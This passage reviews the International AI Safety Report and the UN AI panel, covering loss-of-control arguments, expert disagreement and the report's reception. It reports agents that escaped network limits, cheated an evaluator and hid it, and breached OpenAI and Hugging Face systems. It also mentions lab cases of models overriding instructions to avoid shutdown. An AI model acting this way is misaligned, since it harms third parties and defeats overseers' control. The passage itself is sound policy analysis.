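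A second argument comes from mathematical models of idealised agents. Suppose an agent could bring about any of ten outcomes, and switching it off leads to only one of them. If its goal ranks the ten at random, that outcome comes first only one time in ten, and the other nine times the agent achieves its goal better by staying on. An agent with no fear of death would still have reason to avoid being switched off, provided it could foresee that this would get in the way of its goal. Similar reasoning applies to money, computing power and other resources, because they keep more outcomes available to the agent.

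Finally, people might give up control voluntarily. If automated decisions are cheaper, a company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that does not. Staff who rely on an agent for years may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Governments, courts and armed forces could delegate decisions too. This could happen without AI systems resisting anyone, but if they did resist, earlier delegation would make them harder to stop.

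### Objections and expert opinion in 2024

The mathematical results unrealistically assume that developers pick an agent's goal at random. In the example with ten outcomes, developers can try to train the agent to have exactly the goal that permits shutdown. Philosophical work also suggested that even a random goal would not lead to all of the feared behaviours. The Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI found only weak support for expecting such behaviour under more realistic conditions, consisting of one mathematical result and some early experiments.

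Several newer, more capable models had been easier to control than their predecessors because developers had better tools for training and supervising them. They were also less likely to behave incoherently in unfamiliar situations. The remaining worry, still a hypothesis, was that a capable model might coherently pursue the wrong goal.

Some researchers objected that there had been little progress towards the kind of system others feared. Losing control of a program would also not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades without stopping the internet from working.

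Experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind, because they were not capable enough. About future systems they fell into three camps:

- Some considered loss of control implausible.
- Some considered it likely.
- Some considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

The full edition of January 2025 kept all three groups but described the last one's risk as "modest-likelihood" instead of "low-likelihood", according to a Guardian article republished on e-mc2.gr as *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*.

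There was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control, and no past cases involving advanced AI to base an estimate on. Any estimate also depended on when developers would build much more capable agents and how good the safeguards would be by then, and experts disagreed about both. Several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not explicitly mention loss of control. The Interim Report treated expert opinion as a guide that could not replace research.

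### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described incidents that went beyond laboratory experiments in a September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, without a human directing the individual steps. Also without such direction, they cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

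The known damage was small. Scientific American reported in July that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models, though it was still checking whether the breach affected customer data.

OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later attributed the intrusion, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It said that a highly capable research model, available only internally, was mainly responsible.

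The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It concluded that stopping these agents did not assure that people could control more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one.

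It also did not conclude that society had already lost control. Its definition of loss of control is looser than the interim report's, covering any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident would not count under the interim report's definition, because people stopped the agents. It would be better described as a failure to contain them.

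The agreement of May 2024 concerned much weaker systems, so the incident doesn't refute it. But the agreement was based on those systems' limited capabilities, and that reassurance no longer applied to the best models of 2026. The claim of little progress towards the feared systems had also become untenable. The incident gave the most support to the argument about objectives, because the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks by illegitimate means. This didn't require random goals, so the main objection to the mathematical models doesn't apply here.

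There is less evidence that agents resist being switched off. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 noted that AI systems had overridden safety instructions to avoid shutdown, but this was in controlled laboratory settings.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis and argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They want companies held liable for such failures, an approach that would not depend on a contested theory of catastrophe. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of human-like intentions, because a model produces text that is plausible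 given its training and context.

Their warning is a good reason to discount the panel's more psychological language, such as its comparison of the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. But their explanation of the cause is close to the argument about objectives, which also requires no malice or human-like mind. They and the panel disagree mostly about the remedy. Tighter network security might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and liability would give companies a reason to pay for it. Neither measure alone would stop a model from looking for a forbidden shortcut, and the panel doubts that safeguards designed today will work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

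The three camps still disagree. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, it argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Tucker and colleagues note that, according to the panel's brief, other experts still dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists.

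## How the report was received and revised

The first criticism of the interim report came from its own Expert Advisory Panel. Members had the right to add a note of dissent, and only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland did so. His two notes fill a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the report.

### One dissenter and the chair's promises

Seoighe thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers describe the future of AI as open, but he feared that their language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce the report's influence on policymakers.

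The conclusion gives some support to the view that the report is gloomy. It opens with the possible benefits for education, medicine and research, but it lists mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control among the worst outcomes, and it ends by stressing how high the stakes are. The report is gloomy largely because governments had asked for a study of risks.

In his second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulatory options, as well as human rights assessments carried out before a system is developed or deployed. He called the lack of these assessments a significant omission. The Bletchley governments had ruled out policy recommendations, but the report could have described regulatory options without recommending any.

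In a closing note, Bengio listed shortcomings he saw in the report and attributed most of them to the short time available. He expected the next edition to draw on more of the literature, include more concise judgments and more on the environment, and define more precisely which types of AI it covered. He also wanted more on the global AI divide. He invited civil society groups and the previously excluded companies to submit evidence, and left the final choice of priorities to the contributors.

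### The response in Seoul

In one of the report's forewords, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called it a landmark. In another, the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, expected it to provide groundwork for global collaboration. Lee also hoped further discussion would lead to ways of reducing risk that suited both developing and developed countries. Their governments were about to co-host the Seoul summit, so the praise is not surprising.

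*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) collects the summit's official texts, which are restrained about the report. The leaders of ten countries and the EU left it out of their main declaration, but in an annex they affirmed their intention to use assessments such as this one to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". The ministers of 27 countries noted the report's publication, which did not commit their governments to anything in it, and resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk.

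All 27 countries on the ministers' list had nominated members of the advisory panel. The other three nominating countries, Brazil, China and Ireland, are not on the list, although an EU representative joined the statement. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, nevertheless called the report a good starting point in the UK government's launch announcement and said the writers had taken up his major suggestions.

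Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said the governments at the summit had unanimously welcomed the report. She told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the report could now serve as a basis for policy. The texts show that governments were willing to use it that way, but contain no policy that depends on its findings.

### Press coverage and the question of who was missing

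News coverage focused on the lack of consensus. Computer Weekly's headline was *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, and The Independent's was *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. The UK government's announcement had stressed the same point. Karadeglija (2024), writing for The Canadian Press, also reported that the experts agreed that the AI of the time posed no risk of loss of control.

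Bengio saw the disagreements as a reason to do more research, and argued in his foreword that setting them out honestly would help governments make informed policy. This is a reasonable defence of a scientific review, but the report gave ministers no ranking of which risks to deal with first.

Industry and civil society groups had criticised the Bletchley summit for paying more attention to speculative future risks than to harms already happening. That criticism applies less to the interim report. Its 27-page chapter on risks has about three pages on loss of control, roughly the same as on the labour market, and also covers fraud, bias, privacy and copyright.

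Limited participation was a more serious weakness. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the Seoul summit, like the one at Bletchley, included too few trade unions and civil society groups. The interim report had a similar gap. The five organisations thanked in its acknowledgements for their comments were all based in the UK, and they included Davies's institute and the government's own AI Safety Institute.

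Two contributors wanted a wider range of people involved. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, praised the report as brave but looked forward to hearing more from First Nations peoples in later editions. Chinasa Okolo, who wrote about bias and the underrepresentation of non-Western languages and cultures, made a broader case in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024), written for the Brookings Institution. Okolo called for governments, researchers and civil society advocates from the Global South to take part. The argument is that American companies dominate the field, so the systems people use worldwide will probably reflect Western values and goals, and a group drawn mainly from Western countries could easily overlook harms that occur elsewhere.

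The advisory panel included members from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but it only advised, and most of the writers worked at North American and European institutions.

### The comparison with the IPCC

Bengio and Sunak both named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration, and the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin said the report appeared to be an attempt to copy that model. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and the Oxford Martin School. They judged the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, though one of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had also helped write the interim report.

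The IPCC's influence comes largely from its approval procedure. Scientists write a long assessment from peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary of it line by line. Governments that have agreed to every sentence find it easier to use the findings in policy. The process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. At that speed, an assessment commissioned at Bletchley would have appeared between late 2028 and late 2030.

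Bengio's team took six months, used work that had not passed peer review, and needed no government's approval for its wording. The lack of government approval made the project closer to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply that committee with data and review its drafts, but they do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues, who also describe the committee, doubted that its approach would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

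They also found four limitations in the interim report:

- **Narrow scope:** It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. Bengio's closing note defends the restriction to general-purpose AI as the right decision.
- **Risks only:** Many governments care at least as much about the benefits of AI.
- **Limited participation:** Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone wrote the procedures that gave the chair full editorial control.
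- **Published sources only:** The writers had no way to use classified or company data, or to hear from the public. Bengio's call for evidence went some way towards meeting this objection, but companies could still choose what to submit.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report could be fast, independent and politically authoritative at once, and proposed two. The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC. Another international body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, controlled by independent academics. They considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of government AI safety institutes as hosts and found drawbacks in each. They suggested that the UK-led process might have to continue until a new host was ready.

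### The editions of 2025 and 2026

The UK-led process continued, and the full edition was published on 29 January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, a shorter name that the leaders had already used in Seoul. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), the number of experts had grown from 75 to 96, and the OECD had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN in nominating them. The new edition still covered only general-purpose AI and kept the same three classes of risk.

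The experts still disagreed about the pace of progress and about loss of control, but the revised report explained more directly what this uncertainty meant for governments. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits may be unprepared or find that it is too late to act. The report did not recommend either option.

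The summit that the 2025 edition was meant to inform gave less attention to AI safety. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened its focus to innovation and economic opportunity. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that discussion of risk was practically cut from the programme and that presentations on security threats were moved to other venues.

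The writers also found that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as they explained in an opinion piece for Transformer, a news site about AI. In October 2025 they published a first "Key Update" on advances in reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) and new difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI. A second update followed before the next full edition, which came out on 3 February 2026 ahead of a summit in India.

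The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It was unclear whether it objected to the content or was just withdrawing from international agreements, as it had recently done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The writers could still publish because they had never needed governments' approval. But without the backing of the country where most of the leading developers are based, the report had a weaker claim to address all the governments that mattered.

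### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The table draws on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page and an account by Mila.

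| | Interim report, May 2024 | UN panel, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit; the UK ran the project | A resolution of the UN General Assembly |
| Experts | 75, including 32 nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 40 from 37 countries, serving in a personal capacity |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them | Capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI in seven areas |
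| Duration | About a year at first, with two publications | A standing body with annual reports and shorter briefs |

Neither project makes policy recommendations or covers military AI. But the panel's seven areas do include education, human rights and democracy, which Seoighe had asked for in 2024, as well as the benefits that Pouget and colleagues had found missing. Bengio had promised more on the environment in 2024, but two years later the panel still found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions.

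There are now two assessments, much as Pouget and colleagues proposed, but they wanted governments to help write the UN one. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the treatment of risk without gaining much political authority. The General Assembly chose independent scientists anyway. Bengio leads both projects, so each can easily draw on the other's work, but critics of his judgment will have the same concern about both.

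An article in Tech Policy Press accused the panel of treating AI models as independent operators instead of products that companies make. It argued that this hides human responsibility, and that countries without AI researchers may have no other account to compare with the panel's. The panel can respond in later work. It published a brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in September 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
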